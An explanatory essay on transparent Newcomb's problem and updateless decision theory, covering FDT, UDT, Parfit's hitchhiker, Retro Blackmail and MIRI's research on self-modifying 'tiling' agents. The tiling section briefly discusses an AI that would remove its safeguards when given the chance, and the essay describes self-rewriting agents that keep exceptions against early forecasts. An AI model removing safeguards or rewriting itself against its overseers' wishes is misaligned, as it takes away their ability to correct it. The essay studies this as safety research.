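# Transparent Newcomb's problem and the case for updateless AI agents

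## The two transparent boxes and the argument for choosing a policy first

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle about rational choice, devised by the physicist William Newcomb and first published by the philosopher Robert Nozick in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only box B ("one-boxing") or take both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor that has been right in 99% of past cases has already predicted the agent's choice. It put $1,000,000 in box B if it predicted one-boxing, and otherwise left box B empty. The contents of the boxes will not change after that.

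Decision theory studies how an agent with given beliefs and goals should choose, and its two standard theories disagree about this case. Both use expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability, but they disagree about which probabilities to use. (Dollars stand in for utility throughout.) Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that would be the best news. Learning that one had taken only box B would mean a 99% chance of the million, or $990,000 on average, against $11,000 for taking both. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best effects, and taking box A cannot empty box B. If p is the probability that box B is full, one-boxing brings p × $1,000,000 on average, and two-boxing brings $1,000 more, whatever p is. A CDT agent therefore takes both boxes, and because a good predictor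 expects this, the agent usually gets only $1,000.

People rarely meet anyone who can predict them this well. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) points out that AI systems may meet such predictors often, because other agents can copy or inspect an AI system's source code and weights.

### When the agent can see the million

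Suppose box B is transparent too. In a 1978 paper, the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper discussed a version in which the subject first takes the contents of the opaque box, learns what they are, and then decides whether to take the thousand. Gary Drescher gave the problem its usual form, with two transparent boxes, in his 2006 book *Good and Real*.

An agent that sees a full box will ordinarily update, replacing its prior beliefs with beliefs that take the observation as given. It then compares $1,001,000 for taking both boxes with $1,000,000 for taking only box B. The CDT agent takes both for its usual reason. The EDT agent now does the same, because its choice gives it no further evidence about a box whose contents it can see. If box B is empty, the choice is between $1,000 and nothing, and both agents again take both boxes. The predictor can foresee this, so both agents will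 nearly always find box B empty. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, argues from this that the success of EDT agents in the opaque problem does not generalise and so does not vindicate EDT.

The alternative is to choose a policy, which assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. With two possible observations (full and empty) and two acts, there are four policies. An updateless agent picks the policy that looks best according to its prior, before conditioning on what it has seen, and then follows it. An updateful agent conditions on its observation first and then picks the best act.

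Which policy looks best depends on exactly what the predictor forecasts, a detail that sources often confuse. Under what may be called rule A, the predictor fills box B if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 on seeing box B full. Arbital's online explainer *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* and most of the technical literature use this rule. Other versions start with the agent seeing an empty box, and they need a different rule to make sense. Under rule B, the predictor fills box B if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 on seeing box B empty.

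Take a predictor that is right 99% of the time about whichever response it checks. Under rule A, an agent whose policy is "one box if full, both if empty" gets the million in 99 cases out of 100 and the $1,000 in the other:

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.

An agent that always takes both boxes averages 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. Under rule B, the best policy is to leave the $1,000 if box B is empty and take both boxes if it is full. This looks odd, but it averages 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,990. The same calculation gives the averages for the other policies.

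| Policy | Average under rule A | Average under rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the $1,000 if full, take both if empty | $990,010 | $10,990 |
| Leave the $1,000 whatever is in box B | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Take both if full, leave the $1,000 if empty | $10,010 | $990,990 |
| Always take both | $11,000 | $11,000 |

The best policy under each rule is the worst under the other, so an argument about the transparent problem means little without a stated rule.

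The two rules also differ in what they cost the agent. Under rule A, the agent gives up $1,000 while getting a million. If it finds an empty box, it takes both boxes, because the forecast did not concern that case and a policy of leaving the $1,000 there would only lower its average by $10. Under rule B, the predictor fills the box because the agent is willing to leave with nothing if it finds the box empty. The predictor errs one time in a hundred, and an agent that follows the best policy then leaves the $1,000 behind and gets nothing. Only under rule B can a sensible policy have this result. If the predictor never errs, an agent with this policy never finds the box empty.

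### Parfit's hitchhiker

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), who both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defend one-boxing in the transparent problem under rule A. Their theory, functional decision theory (FDT), has become the best-known attempt to justify that choice. They begin with a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers a lift to the city if the agent will pay $1,000 from a cash machine on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the deal but can detect lies with 99% accuracy, and being left behind is as bad as losing $1,000,000. The question is whether the agent should pay once in the city.

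A CDT agent sees nothing further to gain by paying, and an EDT agent would regard the payment as bad news. Neither can honestly promise to pay, so the driver leaves them both in the desert. Many people feel that the agent should pay. But Yudkowsky and Soares call the case "precisely equivalent" to the transparent boxes, and they suspect that people who would pay the driver but take both boxes are reacting to the framing, since one story has a vivid pile of money and the other a vivid death.

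The equivalence holds for the payoffs. An agent that gets the lift and pays ends at −$1,000, one that gets the lift and keeps the money ends at $0, and one that stays in the desert ends at −$1,000,000. Adding $1,001,000 to each figure gives $1,000,000, $1,001,000 and $1,000, which are the payoffs for one-boxing when box B is full, two-boxing when it is full, and two-boxing when it is empty. However, the equivalence holds only under rule A. Under rule B, the driver would rescue exactly those travellers who would hand over $1,000 after being left to die, and nobody has strong intuitions in favour of paying in that situation.

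Whether the equivalence supports one-boxing is less clear. Yudkowsky and Soares note the moral overtones of the hitchhiker case, where the agent who refuses to pay betrays a rescuer. The intuition that one should pay may come from those overtones, in which case it does not carry over to a predictor to whom the agent has promised nothing. A convinced two-boxer can also reason from the transparent boxes to the hitchhiker case and conclude that, promises aside, the traveller has no reason to pay.

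### Three arguments for leaving the thousand

The first argument is from precommitment, which means binding oneself in advance to an act one would not otherwise choose when the time comes. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that both CDT and EDT agents would precommit to one-boxing if they had advance notice. They argue that if it is rational to precommit to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had, without the trouble and expense of precommitting.

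The premise about advance notice is right for the usual story. MacDermott and colleagues calculate that the commitment raises either agent's expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,010. But a CDT agent has to make it early enough to influence the forecast. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives the example of a predictor that works from the agent's DNA at birth. No later commitment affects that forecast, so a CDT agent would see no point in making one. The philosopher Schwarz reports in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* that undergraduates often argue for one-boxing in this way, and that many of them agree on reflection that their reasoning also covers transparent boxes. Schwarz finds the reasoning most convincing if the agent knows in advance what it will face.

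Binding yourself in advance to leave the $1,000 is easier to defend than leaving it when you are not bound. Binding yourself early enough helps cause the million to be there, whereas leaving the $1,000 later, in front of a full box, only loses you $1,000. A causal decision theorist can therefore approve of the binding and still take the $1,000 if not bound. Yudkowsky and Soares name Simon Burgess and James Joyce as accepting this kind of dynamic inconsistency, in which a rational agent may want a plan beforehand and drop it when the time comes. Yudkowsky and Soares object that a CDT agent would, given the chance, rewrite itself to decide differently in future. Their argument shows that CDT is dynamically inconsistent, but not that the inconsistency is a mistake.

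The argument from the value of information starts from a common principle in economics that a fully rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing whether box B is full. An FDT agent would not, because even without the blindfold it acts as it would have committed itself to act.

Under rule A, which is the rule they state, the blindfold is useless. The forecast concerns what the agent would do on seeing a full box. An EDT agent would take both, and covering its eyes does not alter that fact about it, so box B stays empty. Under rule B the forecast concerns what it would do on seeing an empty box, and the result is the same. A blindfold helps only under a third rule, where the predictor fills box B if it expects the agent actually to take box B alone, whatever the agent may have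 seen. The blindfold then turns the transparent problem back into the opaque one, in which an EDT agent one-boxes and averages $990,000. (A CDT agent gains nothing even so, because it takes both boxes blindfolded.)

MacDermott and colleagues observe that under the third rule, no predictor could be accurate about an agent who one-boxes if and only if the million is absent, because that agent would falsify every forecast. One author avoids this problem by forbidding such policies. MacDermott and colleagues prefer to make the forecast depend on the agent's decision rule, for example on its response to one specified observation, as rules A and B do.

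Even where the blindfold would help, the economists' principle settles little, because it concerns an agent whose surroundings don't respond to predictions of its choices. Here another party acts on what it expects the agent to do with the information, and game theory allows, without paradox, that a player can do worse because others know it is informed.

The remaining argument is from utility, and Yudkowsky and Soares think it gives the other two their force. Agents who follow FDT almost always see a full box, while those who follow CDT or EDT almost always see an empty one. Yudkowsky and Soares say everyone can agree that it would be great news to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT. It would be strange if parents had reason to hope that their children didn't follow the correct theory of rationality.

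The traditional reply is that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality, and that any theory looks good if somebody pays people to follow it. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a predictor that rewarded agents for choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet would prove nothing. But they deny that Newcomb's problem is like this, because the payout depends on what the agent will decide and not on how it reaches the decision, so any agent can get the million by predictably leaving the thousand. Greene takes the same view of the predictor, and adds that two-boxers should stop using the excuse that it rewards irrationality and accept that on their account rational agents end up poorer.

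Greene also identifies the source of the disagreement better than either camp does, by treating the decision theorist as running an experiment and asking what the experiment varies. If it varies the act and holds fixed everything causally independent of the act, the agent who takes both boxes is always $1,000 richer. If it varies the agent's decision theory and lets the predictor respond, then under rule A the agent who leaves the $1,000 on seeing a full box is $979,010 richer on average. Both results are correct. Greene prefers the second experiment because it is odd to treat an agent's own rationality as one more obstacle to its goals. The second experiment is the relevant one for somebody designing an agent before any prediction is made. An agent already looking at a full box needs some further reason to treat the designer's question as its own.

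### How an updateless agent reasons

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009. A UDT agent evaluates its options using its prior, without conditioning on what it observes, and carries out the best one. Under rule A, it compares the four averages in the table, chooses the policy with the highest average, $990,010, and follows that policy when it sees a full box.

FDT reaches the same conclusion by slightly different reasoning. An FDT agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. The predictor has a model of the same function, so in the agent's reasoning the forecast varies with the output, just as two working calculators agree on a sum without exchanging signals. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. When their FDT agent sees a full box, it uses the observation only to identify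 which output it is choosing, the one for the input "full", and does not condition on the box being full.

Let q be the agent's probability of taking both boxes if it sees that box B is empty. Suppose its output for "full" is one-boxing. If the predictor is right, which has probability 0.99, the agent gets the million. If the predictor is wrong, the agent faces an empty box and expects q × $1,000. Its expected payoff is therefore $990,000 + $10q. If the output is instead two-boxing, the agent will most likely see an empty box, and its expected payoff is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99q × $1,000, or $10,010 + $990q. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff for every q, and setting q to 1 reproduces the table's $990,010 and $11,000. This reasoning is peculiar because an agent looking at a full box evaluates two-boxing by imagining that the box is probably empty. It reasons that if its procedure had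 output two-boxing, it would probably not be seeing a full box.

Logic fixes the output of an agent's function, so to consider any other output, the agent has to reason about what would follow if a logical falsehood were true. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that there is no satisfactory general account of how to do this, and they give the agent a graph of the dependencies. MacDermott and colleagues argue that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an FDT agent would find out what it needs to know.

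MacDermott and colleagues represent the problem with causal graphs, which have a node for each variable and an arrow for each direct influence. In the opaque problem, the agent's decision D and the prediction P both have arrows to the payoff U. They add a node for the agent's decision rule, the disposition that fixes how it will respond to whatever it sees. The rule influences D, and it also influences P because the predictor bases its forecast on the rule. Making box B transparent adds an arrow from P to D, because the agent sees the result of the prediction before it decides.

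On this graph, the theories differ in whether the agent evaluates acts or decision rules, and in whether it conditions on P, which it has observed. A CDT agent holds P at "full" and intervenes on D, which cuts D off from the rule behind it. An EDT agent conditions on D, which would ordinarily give it evidence about the rule and, through the rule, about P. But it already knows P, so that path is blocked. For both agents, only the direct path from D to the payoff remains, so they take both boxes for the extra $1,000.

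Suppose the agent evaluates rules but still conditions on "full". With P fixed, a different rule can affect the payoff only through the act, so the rule of taking both boxes yields $1,000 more. Now suppose a CDT agent stops conditioning but still evaluates acts. It is then unsure whether box B is full, but intervening on its act does not change the probability that it is, so taking both is again better by $1,000. The agent must both evaluate rules and stop conditioning on "full" for its choice of rule to affect the payoff through the prediction. MacDermott and colleagues call this combination updatelessness. They avoid the phrase "policy selection" because selecting a policy while conditioning on the observation does not have the desired effect.

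They then sort decision theories along two axes: updateful or updateless, and evidential, causal or functional. This gives six theories. In the transparent problem, the three updateful theories two-box and the three updateless ones one-box. Since updateless CDT one-boxes using ordinary physical causation, one-boxing here doesn't require FDT's logical dependence. Logical dependence does matter in other cases, such as a prisoner's dilemma between two programs with identical code, where an updateless CDT agent defects and an FDT agent cooperates. One can therefore accept the case for choosing a policy first without accepting logical dependence, the more contentious half of FDT.

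### A causal agent that may be a simulation

One can also favour the advance plan without giving up CDT. Aaronson (2005) argued in the blog post *Dude, it's like you read my mind* that anything that reliably predicts a person's choice must run a simulation so detailed that it amounts to a copy of the person. If so, the person facing the boxes cannot tell whether they are the original or the copy inside the predictor.

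Cooper and colleagues consider a CDT agent in the opaque problem that gives equal credence to being real and being simulated. One-boxing gains $1,000,000 if the agent is the simulation, because it causes the predictor to fill the box, and costs $1,000 if the agent is real. The expected advantage of one-boxing is 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. Any credence above 1 in 1,001 in being the simulation is enough to favor one-boxing, provided that the simulated agent cares about the money the real one will receive.

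The idea also works for transparent boxes under both filling rules. Under rule A, the predictor simulates an agent looking at a full box. An agent that sees a full box may be the simulation, so it leaves the $1,000. An agent that sees an empty box knows it is real and takes both. Under rule B, the simulated agent sees an empty box, so an agent leaves the $1,000 if it sees an empty box and takes both if it sees a full one. In each case the CDT agent arrives at the best policy in the table while still updating on what it sees, although what it sees does not always tell it whether it is real.

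Cooper and colleagues examine how far this generalizes. They let other parts of the world depend on the agent's policy in almost any way, and have the agent divide its credence among the places where it might be, roughly in proportion to the expected number of its copies in each. They prove that when this dependence on the policy is differentiable, a CDT agent that expects to follow the best policy to choose in advance never sees any gain in deviating from it.

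However, other policies may pass the same test. In one of their examples, a prisoner's dilemma in which one twin has to decide twice without remembering the first time, a CDT agent can settle on cooperating with probability 0.88, which is the best policy, on always defecting, or on cooperating with probability 0.36, which is the worst. CDT doesn't favor the best policy over the other two.

The approach also depends on strong assumptions about what the agent believes. Not every predictor runs a simulation, and one that reads genes presumably does not. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent might still identify with anything that is bound to act as it does. They consider twins in a prisoner's dilemma who wear differently coloured shoes. If each twin uses the colour to work out which one she is, CDT again leads her to defect. To preserve the advance plan, she has to keep some credence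 in being her sister even while looking at her own shoes, which makes it doubtful that she is still updating in the ordinary way.

The proofs require the randomness in different copies' choices to be independent, and Cooper and colleagues show that this assumption is necessary. They also require the dependence to be continuous, which rules out a predictor that fills the box only for agents certain to one-box. In at least one discontinuous problem, no CDT agent can accept the single best advance policy, provided the agent gives some credence to being each exact copy of itself that might exist and none to being in situations that cannot arise.

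## What a causal agent would make of itself, and what MIRI concluded

Suppose a CDT agent knows that it will face the transparent boxes under rule A, and somebody offers to bind it to the best policy. Before the prediction, the agent would pay up to $979,010 for this, which is the whole gain in its average winnings. After the prediction, it would pay nothing. The predictor has by then examined an agent that takes both boxes, so box B has only a 1% chance of being full, and the binding cannot raise that chance. Its only possible effect is to lose the agent $1,000 if the box is full, so the agent would even pay up to $10 (1% of $1,000) to stay unbound.

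The agent is dynamically inconsistent because it favours the plan before the prediction and rejects it afterwards, even though it wants money at both times.

Some causal decision theorists deny that the label fits, and Yudkowsky (2010) sets out their reply in *Timeless Decision Theory*. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because the Sirens would change what he wanted. A CDT agent expects no such change. It prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000 all along and binds itself early only to influence the predictor. Yudkowsky answers that the predictor foresees late choosers as reliably as early binders, so an agent that leaves the $1,000 gets the same money whenever it decided to do so. If only outcomes matter, the timing should make no difference. Yudkowsky admits at that point that he has not made the case for judging by outcomes alone. This is a large concession, because a two-boxer cares whether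 the agent brought its outcome about.

EDT agents are inconsistent too, as Yudkowsky shows with Newcomb's Soda. Experimenters give each subject one of two sodas at random. One soda creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and its drinkers later receive $1,000,000. The other creates a desire for vanilla, and its drinkers receive nothing. Each subject then picks an ice cream, and anyone who eats vanilla gets an extra $1,000. In the past, 90% of those who picked each flavour had drunk the matching soda. After drinking, an EDT agent expects $900,000 from chocolate and $101,000 from vanilla, so it eats chocolate. But a choice it makes before drinking is no evidence about which soda it will get. At that stage it expects $500,000 from chocolate and $501,000 from vanilla, so it would bind itself to vanilla.

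### Why not leave the choice of decision theory to the AI?

MIRI took up these puzzles because it expected AI systems to become far more capable than people. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, argue that a bad decision by such a system at a critical moment could be catastrophic. Testing cannot rule this out, because the system may face situations its programmers never imagined. The programmers therefore need to understand why its way of deciding should work in those situations, which requires an exact definition of a good decision. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the definition as a standard for judging practical methods, and did not expect anyone to run it as a program.

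A capable AI has every incentive to decide well, and Soares and Fallenstein accept that a CDT agent able to rewrite itself would remove much of its own bad behaviour. But it would use CDT to judge each proposed repair, and would reject some good repairs because CDT rates them as harmful.

Their example is a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and its exact copy. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Events run as follows:

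- At t = 1, the agent may rewrite itself.
- At t = 2, somebody copies it.
- At t = 3, the agent and the copy may each rewrite themselves.
- At t = 4, they play.

At t = 1, a CDT agent sees that the copy will inherit any change it makes to itself. It will get 2 if it turns itself into a cooperator and 1 if it does nothing, so it rewrites itself. (The rewrite must also prevent it from turning back into a defector when it gets a second chance to rewrite itself at t = 3.) Now suppose the agent had no chance to act at t = 1. At t = 3 the copy already exists, and neither can affect the other. If p is the probability that the copy cooperates, the agent gets 2p on average by cooperating and 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1 by defecting. Neither agent rewrites itself, so both defect and get 1 each, even though they are certain to act alike and would each have gotten 2 by cooperating.

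The agent's preferences are the same at t = 1 and t = 3, but the way it works out what would happen if it acted differently has changed. Soares and Fallenstein call the preferences and this method together an optimization target, and they say that a CDT agent's target drifts as more of the world passes out of the agent's causal reach. The agent has a reason to stop the drift, so it would rewrite itself to act from then on in whatever way looks best by its causal reasoning at the moment of rewriting. It has no reason to undo the drift that has already happened.

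### Son-of-CDT and Retro Blackmail

The rewritten agent is called Son-of-CDT. Arbital's *Son of CDT* says the moment of its creation has a "magical significance" for it. Suppose a CDT agent rewrites itself at 7:00 and later faces the transparent boxes under rule A. If the predictor examined the new agent at 8:00, the new agent leaves the $1,000 and nearly always finds box B full. If the predictor examined the old agent at 6:00 and worked out what its successor would do, the successor takes both boxes and nearly always finds box B empty.

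The exception for early forecasts seems perverse, because a predictor at 6:00 can foresee it. But the CDT agent writing the code at 7:00 treats a 6:00 forecast as settled, so it concludes that the exception gains $1,000 whenever box B is full and never costs anything. Any agents that Son-of-CDT goes on to build will make the same exception for forecasts from before 7:00.

Son-of-CDT, the decision theory a CDT agent would build into its successor, varies with the situations the agent expects that successor to face. If it expected large rewards for agents that choose the alphabetically first option, it would build a successor that chooses that way.

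Soares and Fallenstein use blackmail to show how much an agent can lose because of the exception for early forecasts. In the ordinary version, an AI system has grown rich by trading shares, and a researcher who can predict its behaviour has a virus that would crash the market, costing the AI and the researcher at least $150 million each. Once the virus is released, the AI can prevent the crash by paying $100 million within a day. The researcher will release it only if confident that the AI will pay. Paying is then at least $50 million cheaper than refusing, so a CDT agent pays, and the researcher, foreseeing this, releases the virus. An agent that would refuse never receives the demand. A CDT agent with enough warning would bind itself to refuse, just as it would bind itself to leave the $1,000.

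In Retro Blackmail, the researcher already has the agent's original code and forecasts from it. The agent then gets a chance to install a patch that would make it refuse, before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. The researcher knows about this chance and must forecast whether the agent would take it. If it would, releasing the virus is pointless.

A CDT agent turns down the patch because the forecast depends on its original code, which it can no longer influence. If the researcher expects it to install the patch, there will be no virus and the patch will make no difference. If the researcher expects it to decline, the virus will come, and a patched agent will lose $150 million instead of $100 million. An agent sure of the second case would pay $49 million to avoid the patch, because that plus the $100 million ransom is still less than $150 million. An earlier chance to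 install the patch would not help, since the researcher always bases the forecast on the agent's original code.

How much this damages CDT depends on where the agent thinks its influence begins. Soares and Fallenstein hold that even an updateless version of CDT would pay, because its causal influence begins only once its code exists. But in MacDermott and colleagues' graphs, an arrow runs from the agent's decision rule to the prediction. An agent that evaluated its original code this way would count the researcher's forecast as an effect of that code and would refuse to pay.

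An agent that gives some credence to being the simulation, as Cooper and colleagues propose, also has a causal reason to install the patch. If it is the simulation inside the researcher's forecast, installing the patch prevents the blackmail and saves the real agent at least $100 million. If it is the real agent, the patch costs $50 million at most. Any credence above one third in being the simulation is enough to justify installing it, provided the simulated agent cares about the real one's money. The CDT agent in Retro Blackmail must therefore be fairly sure it is not the simulation.

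### What a profitable rewrite proves

A causal decision theorist can grant that a CDT agent would pay to stop following CDT, and still hold that CDT is the right account of rational choice. Yudkowsky attributes a comparison to causal theorists: a person might do well to start believing that the sky is green in return for a million dollars, but the sky would still be blue. Burgess and Joyce accept the inconsistency for this kind of reason, and Schwarz likewise separates whether to bind oneself from what to choose when unbound. Similarly, in moral philosophy, someone who thinks that good results make an act right may also think that people get better results by following simple rules than by calculating, and few philosophers regard this as a contradiction.

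Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish between rewarding a way of thinking and rewarding a predictable choice. That distinction applies here too, and it makes the inconsistency a more serious problem for CDT. But it does not show that taking the $1,000 is irrational when the agent can see that the other box is full, because the predictor has already made its forecast by then.

In *Coherent Care*, Abram Demski (2026), who used to work at MIRI, rejects the idea that CDT and UDT can be reconciled by saying they answer different questions, one about acts and the other about policies. Demski sees an agent as a collection of decisions that serve a common purpose, as a shark's skin and teeth serve the shark, and holds that good advice should not set those decisions against each other. A CDT agent that spends $979,010 to stop its later self from taking $1,000 is in conflict with itself. A causal theorist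 could reply that the agent is spending the money to influence the predictor, and that it restrains its later self only as a means to that.

The dispute matters less for designing AI systems than it appears to. Soares and Fallenstein point out that, by CDT's own standard, one should pay the blackmailer but build agents that refuse. A programmer who accepts CDT therefore has no reason to write a plain CDT agent. Anyone who steals the agent's code will do so after it is written, so writing in a refusal causes the thief not to attempt blackmail. Retro Blackmail works only against an agent whose programmers wrote plain CDT and trusted it to improve itself. It is a good argument against leaving the choice of decision theory to the AI, which was the question Soares and Fallenstein asked, but a weaker one against CDT as a theory.

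Some disagreement about design remains, because a predictor might forecast the AI's behaviour from its programmers' habits or published plans before they write any code. Unlike programmers who follow UDT, those who follow CDT would treat that forecast as settled and build an agent that ignores it.

UDT, which Soares and Fallenstein recommend, combines choosing a policy first with logical dependence of the kind that FDT uses. Choosing a policy first is enough to defeat ordinary blackmail. They add logical dependence for Retro Blackmail, so that the researcher's forecast varies with the agent's choice. They illustrate this with an agent that searches for proofs. It ranks no blackmail as the best outcome, followed by paying $100 million and then losing $150 million, and looks for a policy that provably leads to the best one. It can prove that if its algorithm refuses, the algorithm in the forecast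 refuses too and no virus comes, so it refuses. No computer can carry out this search in general, because it requires an oracle that can determine whether a proof exists. The method also handles chance poorly, since it needs a proof that a policy leads to a particular outcome.

### Agents that have no reason to rewrite themselves

If CDT agents would abandon CDT, would UDT agents keep UDT? In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them over time. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied such agents in 2013, but theirs acted only on what they could prove. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, makes it hard for an agent of that kind to trust a successor that relies on the same proof system. Demski and colleagues turn to agents that maximize expected utility, which do not face this obstacle.

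Demski and colleagues begin with a policy, π, that may include self-modifying actions. Each of these actions has a twin that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unchanged. If a robot can rewire itself with a soldering iron, for example, the twin is to pretend to do so. To find the *effective policy*, eff(π), they replace each self-modifying action with its twin and write the responses that the modification would have forced directly into the policy, repeating this until no self-modification is left. They assume that the process always ends and gives a single answer. The effective policy produces the same outward behaviour as the original.

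Their main assumption, *policy fairness*, is that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. An agent's expected utility can depend on what it does, but not on whether it edited itself in order to do it. Without some such assumption no theorem could hold, because the environment might penalize every agent that doesn't edit itself.

The proof is easiest for UDT 1.1, the second of Dai's two versions of UDT, in which the agent chooses its whole policy at once. Let π be any policy that includes self-modification. Its effective policy, eff(π), includes none, so eff(eff(π)) = eff(π). Since π and eff(π) have the same effective policy, they have the same expected utility by policy fairness. For every policy that includes self-modification, there is therefore an equally good one that does not, so a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

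With the transparent boxes under rule A, rewriting oneself to leave the $1,000 and simply having a policy of leaving it both average $990,010. Before the prediction, however, a CDT agent does not see these options as equal, because it expects to take both boxes unless it rewrites itself. The result is also limited because an indifferent agent may still modify itself, and policy fairness excludes ordinary reasons for a rewrite, such as saving computing time.

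Demski and colleagues find this theorem "not very satisfying" because the agent settles every response in a single calculation at the outset, so it never has to trust its own later decisions. Nobody could build a powerful agent this way either, since real agents have to do new thinking when new situations arise. They want a theorem that meets what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the Vingean principle, which says that an agent should be able to trust a successor even when it cannot predict exactly what the successor will do.

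The earlier version, UDT 1.0, is more promising in this respect. A UDT 1.0 agent still evaluates by its prior, but it chooses one response at a time while uncertain about its others, so it can miss the best combination. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice. It knows which press it is making, but its memory of the first is erased before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If q is its probability that the other press is green, green is worth $10q and red is worth $5(1 − q). Whenever q is below one third, the agent presses red, and it may do so both times. Dai introduced UDT 1.1 in 2010 to correct this.

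A UDT 1.0 agent in such a trap would want to turn itself into a UDT 1.1 agent. Demski and colleagues exclude the trap by adding an assumption of *policy coordination*: if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each of that policy's responses, considered singly, also looks at least as good as the agent's own response. They prove that a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action under policy fairness and policy coordination. This doesn't satisfy them either, because the agent trusts itself only because of the assumption that its decisions are well coordinated.

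Their third theorem comes closer to what they want. The agent knows that its later choice will follow the UDT 1.0 rule, but not which action it will choose. The theorem also requires that each self-modification change only one response, and that the agent in effect know how good its later choice will be. Demski and colleagues compare this second requirement to knowing the value of one's next chess move before knowing the move, and concede that it nearly breaks the Vingean principle.

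They connect this to safety because a safeguard is of little use if the AI would remove it when it got the chance. Recruiting for a 2025 project in *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski wrote that the developers of an AI that would do this are "effectively in a fight with it". The same mathematics could describe when people can justifiably trust an AI, or when an AI would let people correct it. However, the theorems concern whether an agent keeps its way of making decisions, and an agent with harmful goals would keep those goals just as faithfully. Demski also wrote that tiling results were still far from yielding concrete advice.

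### Later theorems, and MIRI's change of course

Work on tiling has continued on a small scale. Demski (2026), in *Understanding Trust project update*, describes a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, as an incremental improvement. The first paper treated self-modifications as a special class of actions that always work, while in the second the agent thinks any action might disrupt its own computation.

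*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the third theorem's requirement that the agent know how good its later choice will be. If its knowledge falls short by at most ε, no self-modification looks better than the best alternative by more than ε. Under further assumptions about how its choices fit together, a learning agent's average advantage from modifying itself shrinks to zero over time. This average is a weak safety guarantee because a rewrite could still look much better on rare occasions, and an agent needs only one such occasion to change itself permanently. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) uses computability theory to find limits on what an agent can verify about a proposed change to itself.

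MIRI has largely moved on from this work. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI said that its focus on agent foundations, the research programme that includes this work, began in 2013, and named policy and communications as its new priority. In its newsletter that year, MIRI explained that it had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and, relatively speaking, more hopeful about international agreements to halt frontier AI development. Demski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, reported that MIRI had eliminated its agent foundations team. Replying to Roko on the Effective Altruism Forum, a member of MIRI's communications staff said that some alignment research continued, "though much less than before". None of these statements withdraws the arguments for UDT. Demski, who by then knew of no one else still working on tiling, has since joined the research organisation AFFINE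 and, according to the MATS mentor profile *Abram Demski*, is now modelling trust between agents that do update on what they observe.

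## Objections to building updateless agents

Under rule B, the best policy can leave an agent with nothing when it could have had $1,000. In Bomb, a case from the philosopher William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the agent's life is at stake. The agent must take one of two open boxes. Left is free but contains a live bomb, which will burn the agent slowly to death. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor who died long ago put the bomb in Left because she expected the agent to take Right, and she left a note saying so. She errs once in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) cases. The agent is alone in the universe and will never face a predictor again, but under FDT it should still take Left.

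An agent that would take Left even after seeing the bomb almost always finds Left empty and pays nothing. It burns to death in one case in 10²⁴, a far smaller risk of dying than people take when they drive across town to save $100. If burning to death is as bad as losing a sum of money D, this agent's average loss is D/10²⁴. An agent that would take Right pays $100 in practically every case. Judged in advance, taking Left is therefore the better policy unless D is more than $100 × 10²⁴, or $10²⁶.

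This calculation assumes that the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing a bomb, which makes the case an instance of rule B. Wei Dai points out in a comment on MacAskill's critique that the story doesn't specify this. If the predictor simulated an agent looking at an empty Left box, the simulated agent would take Left. A bomb could then be in Left only if the predictor had made a mistake, and a UDT agent too would take Right.

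MacAskill objects that the agent faces no uncertainty by the time it chooses. MacAskill's Guaranteed Payoffs principle says that an agent certain of its situation, and of what each act will bring, should choose the act with the highest payoff. Defenders of FDT reply that an agent who burns has made a very good bet and lost. But this agent can still take the other box when it learns that it would burn, whereas a gambler who learns that a bet has lost has already given up the stake.

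Dai thinks one version of the objection succeeds against UDT as a theory for humans. Suppose the simulation saw a bomb. Then an agent who sees a bomb may be the simulation. If the agent cares only about itself, its choice matters only if it is real, so it should take Right. UDT cannot express this kind of selfishness because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". Dai sees no reason to build an AI with such values.

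A CDT agent that may be the simulation, and cares about the real agent's money, could settle on either box. If it expects to take Left, real agents almost never see a bomb, so when it sees one it is nearly certain that it is simulated, and the break-even value of D is again $10²⁶. If it expects to take Right, real and simulated agents see bombs about equally often, and it takes Right whenever D is above $200.

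### Which problems will the agent meet?

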